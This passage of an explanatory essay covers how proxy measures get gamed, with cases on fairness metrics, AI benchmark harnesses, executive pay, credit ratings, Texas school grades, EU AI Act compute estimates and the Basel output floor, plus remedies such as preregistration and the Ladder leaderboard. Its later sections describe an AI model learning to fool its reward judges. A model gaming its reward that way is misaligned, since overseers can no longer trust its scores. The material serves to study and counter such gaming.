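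Improving the program can't always remove the conflict. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, let $\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\mathrm{FPR}$ be the true and false positive rates, and let $\mathrm{PPV}$ be the precision.

1. Out of $N$ applicants, the program approves $pN \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ good borrowers and $(1-p)N \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ defaulters.
2. Among the approved, the ratio of defaulters to good borrowers is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$.
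3. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives
$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot \mathrm{TPR}.$$

Suppose the bank improves the program until precision and the true positive rate are both 75% in each group. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 37.5% in Group 1 and 10.7% in Group 2. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never approves a defaulter or never approves a good borrower.

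Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* in 2017. A year earlier, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same risk in every group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and so do people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate.

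Both papers drew on a dispute about COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's developer replied that a given rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Each side had chosen a real measure of fairness, and the proofs show how both sets of figures could be correct.

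In *Fairness Hacking* (2024), Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff describe how a developer can exploit this freedom. They compare it with *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In *inter-metric* fairness hacking, the developer searches for a definition of fairness that the system satisfies, as the bank could with the table above. In *intra-metric* fairness hacking, the developer keeps the definition but changes which characteristics, such as sex or age, the analysis includes.

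Suppose a lender approves 60% of older men and younger women, but only 40% of younger men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people. The lender passes separate checks by sex and by age, but a check that combines them shows a gap of 20 percentage points.

Meding and Hagendorff think that remedies for p-hacking can help with the intra-metric form, while remedies for the inter-metric form are still at an early stage. A worst-of rule, which requires a system to pass every definition of fairness, doesn't work for the inter-metric form because it would reject almost every imperfect system, however carefully built, when the underlying rates differ. Averaging the gaps isn't much better, because a large gap in one measure may matter far more to the people it affects than a small gap in another. Someone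 has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in each case.

### Telling a better measurement from a convenient one

An unusual metric or harness isn't necessarily a trick, since the usual one may be bad. It is useful to ask whether the testers chose it before they saw the result. METR did so with its rule on cheating. OpenAI partly did so with Astra, because it argued for the two settings before it released Astra, but only after the Standard harness had given Sol a low score. Choosing early isn't enough by itself, since a developer may already know which harness suits its model.

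A fair comparison also treats rival systems the same way. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% fails this test, although both scores are accurate. When rivals can't use identical settings, a fair comparison would at least give each one its developer's recommended settings and a similar budget. Otherwise, the score may still describe one system well, but it is weak evidence of which system is better.

Finally, the measure has to match the claim it is used to support, because the same number can be right for one claim and useless for another.

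| Claim | Relevant result |
|---|---|
| Astra beats Sol at these games when both have the same minimal interface | 62.7% against 7.8% |
| Astra can solve these games with memory features that customers can use | 99.9% |
| Astra is an AGI | none of the twelve scores, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming this |
| Sol can complete long software tasks within the rules | 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 |
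| The bank gives good borrowers in both groups an equal chance | 75% against 50%, so the claim is false |

The claim needs its own check because a metric can be chosen early and even-handedly and still not support it. Even if the bank had chosen precision years before it built the program, and every other bank used precision too, equal precision would not show that good borrowers in Group 2 had the same chance of a loan.

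## Evidence from pay, credit ratings, school grades and regulation

Real institutions often make choices like those of the invented bank in the fairness example. In four of the cases below, the rules or the people applying them let the more favourable measure count. The fifth case is a rule for banks that makes the less favourable measure count.

| Case | Target | Proxies | Who chooses, and when |
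|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | the CEO's contribution to the company | measures such as share return and accounting profit | the board, after the results |
| Credit ratings | how risky a security is | ratings from competing agencies | the issuer, after seeing the ratings |
| Texas school grades | how well a school teaches | scores for achievement and for progress | a published formula, before the results |
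| EU AI Act | how capable an AI model is | estimates of the computation used in training | the developer, usually before training |
| Basel output floor | how risky a bank's loans are | the bank's own model and a standard calculation | a published formula, before the results |

### Executive pay

A CEO's bonus often depends on several performance measures, so the weight on each matters when they disagree. Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011), in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, argue that some powerful CEOs get their boards to shift weight towards whichever measure did better. In their model, CEOs can do this because they know more than outsiders and pay contracts are opaque.

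A simplified version shows how one could detect this. Suppose a contract gives equal weight to two results, $x$ and $y$, and pays $b$ per point. If the board shifts weight towards the better result, the CEO's pay is

$$\text{pay} = a + b\left[\frac{x+y}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{|x-y|}{2}\right],$$

where $a$ is fixed pay and $\lambda$ is the size of the shift. With $\lambda = 0$ the board keeps to the contract, and with $\lambda = 1$ it applies a best-of rule. Say $b$ is \$100,000, the share return earns 10 points and profit earns 2. The contract promises a bonus of \$600,000. If the board moves the weights from 50:50 to 75:25 ($\lambda = 0.5$), the bonus is \$800,000, and under a full best-of rule it is \$1 million.

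The last term depends on the gap between the two results. Under the original contract, a CEO earns nothing extra just because the measures differ, so if pay rises with the gap, the weights have probably changed. An outsider can therefore look for reweighting without seeing the contract. Morse and colleagues derived a term for rigged pay from their model and looked for it in US data. They estimate that rigging accounts for at least 10% of the sensitivity of pay to performance. If a CEO gets \$1 million more in a good year than in a bad one, at least \$100,000 of that difference comes from rigging by this estimate.

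Wan (2013), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objects that almost all firms change their incentive contracts after the fact, not just those with powerful CEOs. The original analysis didn't control for this, so it credited the average change to power. A small example shows how that can happen:

1. In half of the firms the two measures agree, and in the other half they differ by one unit.
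2. Whenever they differ, every board adds 3 units of pay, however powerful its CEO is.
3. Half of the CEOs have a power score of 1 and half have a score of 2, in both groups of firms.
4. A regression of pay on power multiplied by the gap, with no separate term for the gap, gives a coefficient of about 1.6. It should be 0, because power makes no difference.

Wan also argues that changing a contract afterwards may be good practice. For example, a board might put less weight on profit if a fall in the oil price wiped it out. Morse, Nanda and Seru replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* (2014) that such sensible changes can't explain another of their findings, that the firms concerned later lost value. This finding weakens the innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a company in trouble might both rewrite its contracts and lose value.

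The dispute is mostly about which CEOs benefit. If Wan is right that nearly every firm changes its contracts, reweighting may be more common than the original paper suggests. Data on how often boards shift weight towards the *worse* result would help, because a board that was only correcting for luck would do this whenever the better result was the lucky one.

### Credit ratings

Companies and banks that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate them. According to Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, a bank that disagrees with an agency about a rating can adjust the numbers or try a competitor, and it pays only for a rating it wants (quoted in a 2008 presentation by Skreta and Veldkamp).

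Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, suggest that inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the 2000s because securities had become more complex. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment by issuers doesn't by itself explain the timing. In their model, every agency is right on average, but the issuer sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before selling the asset. Agencies largely agree about simple assets, so an issuer gains little by shopping around, but they disagree more about complex ones, so the issuer gains more.

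The earlier section on picking the highest score gives a rough sense of the size of this selection effect. Suppose the agencies' errors, measured in notches (one notch is the step from AA to AA+), are independent and normally distributed.

| Typical error of one agency | Overstatement, best of two ratings | Overstatement, best of three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 notches (simple asset) | 0.1 notches | 0.2 notches |
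| 2 notches (complex asset) | 1.1 notches | 1.7 notches |

If getting a second rating costs the issuer as much as half a notch is worth, it will shop for ratings only when the asset is complex. Shopping could therefore have begun when securities became more complex, even if no agency lowered its standards. The last column shows why Skreta and Veldkamp expect more competition among agencies to make the problem worse. They also consider letting investors commission the ratings, which would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for ratings.

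One test for shopping is to compare securities that have one published rating with those that have two. If issuers hide bad ratings, a security with a single AAA may have failed to get one from another agency, so single-rated securities should do worse. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found this pattern in structured securities, which are slices of large pools of loans. By January 2008, agencies were more likely to have downgraded slices with only one rating, and those downgrades tended to be more severe. But the effect was strongest for slices rated only by Standard & Poor's, so part of it may reflect that agency's standards.

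Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite in AAA slices of collateralised debt obligations, a particularly complex type of structured security. Slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. They attribute this to *catering*, in which an agency raises its rating to match a more lenient competitor's.

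The two findings are compatible, since they cover different sets of securities and McGuire described both kinds of behaviour. Catering is harder to correct than shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp assume in their model that each agency is right on average, so an investor who saw every rating could average them and remove most of the overstatement. If agencies adjust their ratings to keep customers, they share an error that publishing every rating won't reveal.

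### School grades in Texas

Texas gives each state school a grade from A to F. The Texas Education Agency's *2026 Accountability Manual* (2026) sets out three areas, called domains:

- Student Achievement covers results on the state's tests, graduation rates and how ready students are for college, a career or the military.
- School Progress has two parts. One counts students who grew by at least a year academically, or who failed to reach the lowest passing level last year and reached it this year. The other compares the school's achievement with that of schools with a similar share of poor students.
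- Closing the Gaps looks at results for separate groups of students, such as ethnic groups and students from poor families.

The Bush Center, a policy institute in Dallas, explains how the state combines them. The higher of the first two scores makes up 70% of the overall score, and Closing the Gaps makes up the other 30%:

$$\text{overall} = 0.7 \times \max(\text{achievement},\ \text{progress}) + 0.3 \times \text{gaps}.$$

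An overall score of 90 or more is an A, 80 to 89 is a B, 70 to 79 is a C, 60 to 69 is a D, and anything lower is an F. Suppose a school scores 62 for achievement, 85 for progress and 74 for closing gaps.

| How the first two scores combine | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Higher one counts (the actual rule) | $0.7 \times 85 + 0.3 \times 74 = 81.7$ | B |
| Average | $0.7 \times 73.5 + 0.3 \times 74 = 73.7$ | C |
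| Lower one counts | $0.7 \times 62 + 0.3 \times 74 = 65.6$ | D |

Texas treats a D or an F, but not a B, as unacceptable. After five unacceptable years in a row, the state must try to close the school or replace the district's elected board.

The state's defence is that schools don't choose where their students start. A school whose ten-year-olds arrive two years behind can teach them very well and still have low achievement scores. In a statement reproduced in Pine Tree ISD's *TEA A-F Rating* (2026), the state argues that its system gives every school a chance of a high rating wherever its students begin, and reports that 49% of rated high-poverty schools earned an A or a B in 2026, up from 47% in 2025. Texas Policy Research's *Texas A-F School Ratings Stay Flat as District Ratings Improve* adds that 396 of them earned an A, and says these figures should be read with the formula in mind.

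The figures alone can't show how much the formula helped. Finding out would require recalculating every grade with the achievement score instead of the higher score and counting how many changed.

The main criticism is that the grade doesn't show which score produced it. A parent who sees a B may assume that most students are doing well for their age, though the school in the example scored only 62 for achievement. Achievement and progress also measure different things. Parents may want to know how much students have learned in total, but a state deciding whether to close a school needs to know how much the school taught them, and progress is the better measure of that. Under this system, a school with a high achievement score can earn an A even if its students would have done just as well elsewhere.

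The formula also affects incentives, because the school in the example could raise its achievement score from 62 to 84 without improving its grade. The effect is less extreme than in the earlier example, where a company put all its effort into writing, because the two Texas scores come largely from the same tests and teaching that raises one will often raise the other. A school might still concentrate on students just below the passing level, who count towards progress if they cross it.

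Random error also raises the score a little. If the true scores for achievement and progress are both 75 and each has an independent error of 3 points, taking the higher score adds 1.7 points on average, or 1.2 points after the 70% weighting. That can lift a school over a grade boundary, but not from a D to a B.

The best evidence on how Texas ratings affect students comes from the 1990s, before the state adopted this formula. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes, Jennings and Jencks (2016) compared students whose high schools faced different kinds of pressure from ratings and followed them into adulthood. Where a school risked the lowest rating, test scores rose, and its students were later more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. Pressure to reach a *higher* rating had no overall benefit, and it greatly reduced low-scoring students'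 later education and earnings. Schools under this second kind of pressure had often classified such students as needing special education, which exempted them from the tests. Pressure from ratings can therefore lead schools either to real teaching or to gaming, depending partly on which is the easier way to reach the next rating.

### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, who must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This total, the *training compute*, is a proxy for capability. Developers can't measure it directly, so they have to estimate it.

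The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They describe two methods:

- The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved: $C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$.
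- The architecture method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many large language models, this is roughly $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found that the simple formula works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations, compared with $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ from a detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the hardware and architecture methods usually agree but can differ by a factor of up to two.

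Small differences matter near the threshold. A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Its developer used 8,000 chips for 39 days, and each chip had a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | $6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (8 \times 10^{12})$ | $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ | no |
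| Detailed count | simple formula plus 7%, as for Llama | $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ | yes |
| Hardware, 40% of maximum speed | $8{,}000 \times 3.37 \times 10^6 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4$ | $1.07 \times 10^{25}$ | yes |

All three estimates are within 30% of one another, so the developer could defend any of them. The hardware estimate is also sensitive to how fast the chips ran. The model would be exactly at the threshold if they ran at 37.5% of their maximum speed, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

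The 30% margin alone leaves some room. If the true figure is $T$ and the reported figure is $R$, then $T$ has to lie between $0.7R$ and $1.3R$, which means that

$$\frac{T}{1.3} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{T}{0.7}.$$

A model that took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations could be reported as taking as few as $9.3 \times 10^{24}$. If the true figure is between $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, an acceptable estimate can fall on either side of the $10^{25}$ threshold. The margin of error exists because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training. A developer who deliberately picked the lowest figure would be abusing the margin, but might still satisfy its wording.

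Developers can also change what they have to count. According to the European Commission, they must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, even for discarded samples, unless the data is public. Suppose the model above also needed $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to generate synthetic training data. Its total under the simple formula would be $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ if the data stayed private and $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ if the developer published it. A smaller model can also acquire much of its ability by learning from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, but the compute used to train the parent doesn't count.

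The guidelines limit this freedom by requiring developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and to keep monitoring their compute if the first estimate is below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as high-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers don't have to send the Commission estimates that fall below the threshold, so the Commission is least likely to see the most doubtful estimates.

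There seems to be no documented case of a developer and the Commission disagreeing about whether a model is above the threshold. The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these concerned safety, security, copyright and training data.

For the largest models, the choice of method hardly matters. Even if Llama's developer used the whole margin, it couldn't report less than about $2.9 \times 10^{25}$, which is still above the threshold. The models that could fall on either side of the threshold are mostly smaller ones well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged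 the Commission to update it. If the Commission raises the threshold to just below the leading models, a 30% margin will matter much more.

### A floor under banks' own estimates

Bank regulators gave firms even more freedom and later took some of it back. A bank must hold capital (money from its shareholders that can absorb losses) in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*, which are its loans multiplied by a weight for their risk. Since the 2000s, large banks have been able to calculate these weights with their own models if their supervisor approves. Banks benefit from low risk estimates because a lower weight lets them hold less capital, which usually raises shareholders' returns.

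In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compared banks' models by asking the banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. The results differed enough to move an outlier bank's capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%. The comparison does not show that banks had biased their models.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found more direct evidence in German loan data. Banks switched from the standard system to their own models at different times, so the researchers could compare similar loans under each. The models underestimated default rates. Loans made under them had lower risk weights but defaulted more often than loans under the standard system. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

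In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor*. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives:

$$\text{RWA} = \max(\text{RWA}_{\text{own model}},\; 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}).$$

Since a high figure is unfavourable to the bank, this is a worst-of rule with a discount. Suppose a bank has €200 billion of mortgages. Its own model gives them an average weight of 15%, and the standard calculation gives 30%. With a capital requirement of 8%, the results are:

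| Basis | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model | €30 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Output floor | €43.5 billion | €3.48 billion |
| Standard calculation | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |

The floor applies because €43.5 billion is more than €30 billion. The bank keeps some of the benefit of its model, but gains nothing by lowering its own estimate from €43 billion to €30 billion. It could still gain by lowering an honest estimate of €55 billion to €43.5 billion, so the floor limits the gaming without eliminating it.

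Banks object that the floor ignores real differences in risk. If the 15% in the example is accurate, the bank has to hold 45% more capital than its risk warrants. European banks with large, historically safe mortgage books have made this argument most strongly. They add that the floor may encourage riskier lending. Once it applies, two loans with the same standard weight require the same capital even if the bank's own model rates one as riskier, so the bank has a reason to prefer the riskier loan with the higher interest rate.

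Both the objection and the case for the floor can be right, because a supervisor who sees a risk weight of 15% can't easily tell whether the mortgages are safe or the model understates their risk. The 72.5% floor is a compromise between the two risks, and the EU is phasing it in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

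## Designing measures that withstand the choice

The output floor caps what a bank can gain from a lenient model, whichever model is right. Other remedies force the measured party to choose before it sees a result, limit what it learns from its scores, or test the winner against evidence it couldn't influence. No remedy works against every kind of gaming, so a designer has to know whether a score is too high because someone picked a lucky one or because the optimiser has learned to fool the judges.

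### Choosing before the results exist

In *preregistration*, researchers publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them before they have any data. The company in the running case would name its judge before scoring anything. This removes the selection effect, which added 1.3 points in the earlier example. The company could still name judge C because C is known for giving high scores, or train its model to score well with C. The selection effect also remains if the company announces in advance that it will use the highest score from several judges.

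*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two did. Other things may have changed too, but registration probably contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%.

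Registering an outcome doesn't guarantee that researchers will report it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified beforehand.

- On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones.
- They added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.
- In 58 trials (87%), the discrepancies were serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter.
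- The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

Each undeclared outcome gives researchers another chance at a lucky result. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that let researchers change which outcomes they report as long as they disclose the change, but most of these papers didn't disclose it.

Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that COMPare often relied on the original registry entry, which can be vague or out of date, and ignored later amendments. Some of the mismatches may therefore have legitimate explanations. But only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so outsiders often had no better record to check.

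AI developers can evade preregistration more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can try three judges on Monday, see scores of 6, 5 and 9, and on Tuesday register the judge that gave the 9. To prevent this, someone else has to keep the test questions from the developer until it has committed to a judge.

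### Publishing every attempt

Disclosure leaves the company free to choose but makes the choice less valuable. The company can still put the 9 in its headline, but it must also publish the 6 and the 5, the rule it used, and the number of model versions it tried. Readers can then recompute the score under another rule or shrink it by the right amount. METR made this kind of disclosure when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

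Disclosing this information takes little effort, though a company may not want its rivals to see its failures. The bigger weakness is that readers often don't use it. For example, news outlets made the mismatched comparison with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% despite OpenAI's footnote about its harness.

Disclosure also requires someone who can count the attempts. Chatbot Arena's operators know how many private versions each company submitted, because every vote passes through their site. Nobody outside a company knows how often it ran a public benchmark on its own computers, and the sensitivity curves described earlier can't reveal it.

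Publishing the scores from every proxy doesn't correct errors the proxies share. If three scores are wrong in the same way, publishing all three makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Telling contestants less about their scores

Publishing a score also helps the optimiser see which changes worked. Machine-learning competitions have had this problem for years. Contestants submit answers to a fixed set of questions, the organiser scores them against hidden solutions, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best result.

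Suppose the competition has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of coin tosses. Each list gets about half of the answers right, with small differences due to luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, then takes a majority vote across all 1,000 lists for each question. The final list should score about 60% on the leaderboard, although the same method would get 50% on new questions.

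*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simple algorithm that makes such attacks much less effective. It uses the *loss*, here the share of wrong answers, so lower is better.

1. The organiser chooses a margin $\eta$, such as 0.01.
2. When a team submits a list, the organiser calculates its loss on the hidden solutions.
3. If this is lower than the team's displayed loss by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard shows the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
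4. If not, the leaderboard shows the old loss again.

| Submission | Actual loss on the hidden solutions | Loss needed to move the display | Displayed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | any | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.196 | below 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.187 | below 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.184 | below 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.178 | below 0.18 | 0.18 |

The coin-tosser now learns very little. The loss of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.005, so one of the 1,000 lists will probably move the display from 0.50 to 0.49. The next move requires a loss below 0.48, which is four standard deviations below the mean. The chance that any of the lists has a loss that low is only about 3%.

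The general guarantee comes from counting. The displayed loss can fall only about $1/\eta$ times, or 100 times here, however many lists the team submits. All the team learns is which submissions moved the display and to what value. This limits the number of different histories that could occur, and Blum and Hardt then add up the risk of a misleading result over all of them, much as the Bonferroni correction does. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden solutions, the displayed loss is very likely to differ from the true loss of the team's best submission by at most something of the order of

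$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. The Ladder's error bound barely worsens as $k$ grows, but it shrinks only in proportion to $1/n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden solutions. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as many hidden solutions, compared with four times as many for ordinary sampling error. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the rate to $1/n^{0.4}$ by adding randomness, so that halving the bound takes a little under six times as many.

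Blum and Hardt also simulated an attack. As submissions increased, scores quickly became inaccurate under the existing system at Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, while the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were nearly identical, with no statistically significant differences. That competition had little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is attacking, but not that it stops real cheating.

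An honest team can't see an improvement smaller than the margin, and a dishonest team can still open more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder then needs hidden data roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a company has 27 accounts, the Ladder needs about 27 times as much hidden data to keep the error as low as with one account. Private testing of 27 model versions raises a similar problem if each version gets its own score.

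The Ladder also protects only against learning the quirks of one set of hidden solutions. If judge C supplied those solutions, the Ladder counts a trick that fools C on every possible question as a real improvement.

### Keeping the weights uncertain

Students who don't know what an exam will cover have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended using this uncertainty in civil-service tests in 1830, and Ederer and colleagues examine when it works in pay schemes. They consider workers who find one of two tasks easier but whose employer doesn't know which (see the section on effort).

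Suppose an employer needs both good writing and careful fact-checking. For a natural writer, a unit of fact-checking takes 1.2 times as much effort as a unit of writing, and for a natural checker the reverse is true. Both workers are willing to do 22 units of their easier task, or 10 units of each task, since $10 + 1.2 \times 10 = 22$.

If both tasks pay \$11 a unit, a natural writer earns \$242 by only writing and \$220 by splitting the work evenly. To make the even split worthwhile, fact-checking has to pay 1.2 times as much as writing. But for a natural checker, writing has to pay more than fact-checking. The employer could offer a choice of two contracts, one designed for each type of worker.

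| Contract | Natural writer, only writing | Either type, even split | Natural checker, only facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For writers: writing \$10, facts \$12 | \$220 | \$220 | \$264 |
| For checkers: writing \$12, facts \$10 | \$264 | \$220 | \$220 |

Each type prefers the contract meant for the other and then does only the easier task. Adding a fixed payment of, say, \$50 to the writers' contract would attract writers, but also checkers, who would earn \$314 by only checking facts. Whatever the employer does with the fixed payments, at least one type works on a single task.

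Now suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task to pay for, at \$22 a unit. A natural writer who only writes gets either \$484 or nothing, an average of \$242. Splitting output evenly between the two tasks guarantees \$220. Someone who dislikes risk will accept a somewhat lower average to reduce it.

In symbols, let the chosen task pay $\beta$ a unit and the other pay a share $s$ of that. Let $\lambda$ be the extra cost of the harder task (1.2 here) and $r$ the worker's aversion to risk. If the worker does any of the harder task, the gap between the two efforts is

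$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-s)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda - s}{1 - s\lambda}\right).$$

The gap shrinks as the worker becomes more averse to risk and as the two possible pay schemes become more different. For the coin toss above, a natural writer would divide the work like this:

| What the worker would pay to avoid a coin toss for \$100 | Units of writing | Units of fact-checking |
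|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 22 | 0 |
| \$5 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| \$43 | 10.5 | 9.6 |

Random weights have a price, because workers want higher average pay in return for the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a suitable published contract is better for the employer in any of these cases:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, and so can offer the right contract directly.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy, so equal rates already allow an even split. The one exception is when the measures' errors are perfectly correlated.
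- The worker doesn't mind risk enough to do both tasks.
- The employer values balance less than the worker values specialising.

Random weights work best when the worker's preference is slight, when risk aversion is strong, or when the measures are precise or have correlated errors. In extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew each worker's type.

The comparison covers only pay schemes that are linear after the coin flip. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could give workers the same incentives at lower cost, but they think workers would struggle to understand it. That confusion can sometimes benefit the employer, though. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports field and laboratory experiments in which complexity hid some features of an incentive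 scheme from workers, who then put in more effort than fully rational workers would.

Manheim points out that secrecy also makes a scheme look unfair and weakens trust, and people may resent this more than some gaming. Keeping only the coin toss unknown is milder than keeping the whole rule secret, because everyone can see both possible outcomes in advance.

### Choosing after the work is done

In a 2014 version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues also let the employer choose between the two pay schemes after seeing the results. An employer who wants to save money picks whichever scheme pays less. If each scheme pays for only one task, this choice amounts to a worst-of rule, and the worker gets $\beta \min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results.

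This balances effort better than a coin toss because the more a natural writer neglects the facts, the more likely the facts are to determine their pay. It also exposes the worker to less risk. For the employer, it is at least as good as the coin toss whenever both schemes get the worker to do both tasks and balanced effort is worth having.

It works even on someone who doesn't care about risk, which matters for AI training because training pushes up a model's expected reward regardless of risk. If the company picks one of three judges at random for each answer, the expected reward is the average of the three scores. In the earlier example, a worthless answer scored −1, −1 and 9, so under random selection it still averages 2.33 and beats an honest answer that scores 2 from every judge. Random selection saves the company the cost of two judges but gives no more protection than averaging all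 three scores.

Under the worst-of rule, the calculation for a worker who doesn't mind risk is different. Suppose the worker leads by $d$ on the easier task, and $\theta$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two measurement errors. The harder task then has the lower result with probability $\Phi(d/\theta)$, and only extra effort on the task with the lower result raises the pay. The worker is content when the last bit of effort on each task earns the same relative to its cost:

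$$\Phi(d/\theta) = \lambda\,\Phi(-d/\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi(d/\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1.2$, $d$ is only $0.11\,\theta$. If the two errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of one unit, the worker does 0.16 units more of the easier task. Setting risk aversion to zero in Ederer and colleagues' equation gives the same result.

A designer can also build a form of risk aversion into the reward, for example by replacing each score $p$ with $-e^{-p}$ before averaging. A point lost on a low score then counts for much more than a point gained on a high one. With this change, the honest answer gets −0.14 and the worthless one −1.81. Unlike under the uncertainty-weighted score discussed earlier, a higher score from one judge never lowers an answer's reward.

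Neither the coin toss nor the adjusted average helps when every verdict is a pass or a fail. Ederer and colleagues note that random weights wouldn't balance effort, even for a worker who dislikes risk, if effort changed only the chance of success on each task. Similarly, the average depends only on how many judges passed the answer, whatever two numbers stand for pass and fail. The rule has to use the verdicts jointly, for instance by requiring all three to be passes.

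### A check the optimiser never sees

All the rules so far use the judges' own scores, which can't reveal an error that the judges share. To detect such an error, the company needs a *held-out proxy*, a measure it doesn't use to train the model or choose a version. If the panel's score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the model has probably learned to please the panel.

Kaggle uses one part of the hidden solutions for the public leaderboard and the rest for the final ranking, after the competition has closed. This split removes the effect of overfitting to the public part from the final ranking. It can't reveal a mistake in how someone wrote the solutions, since both parts would contain it.

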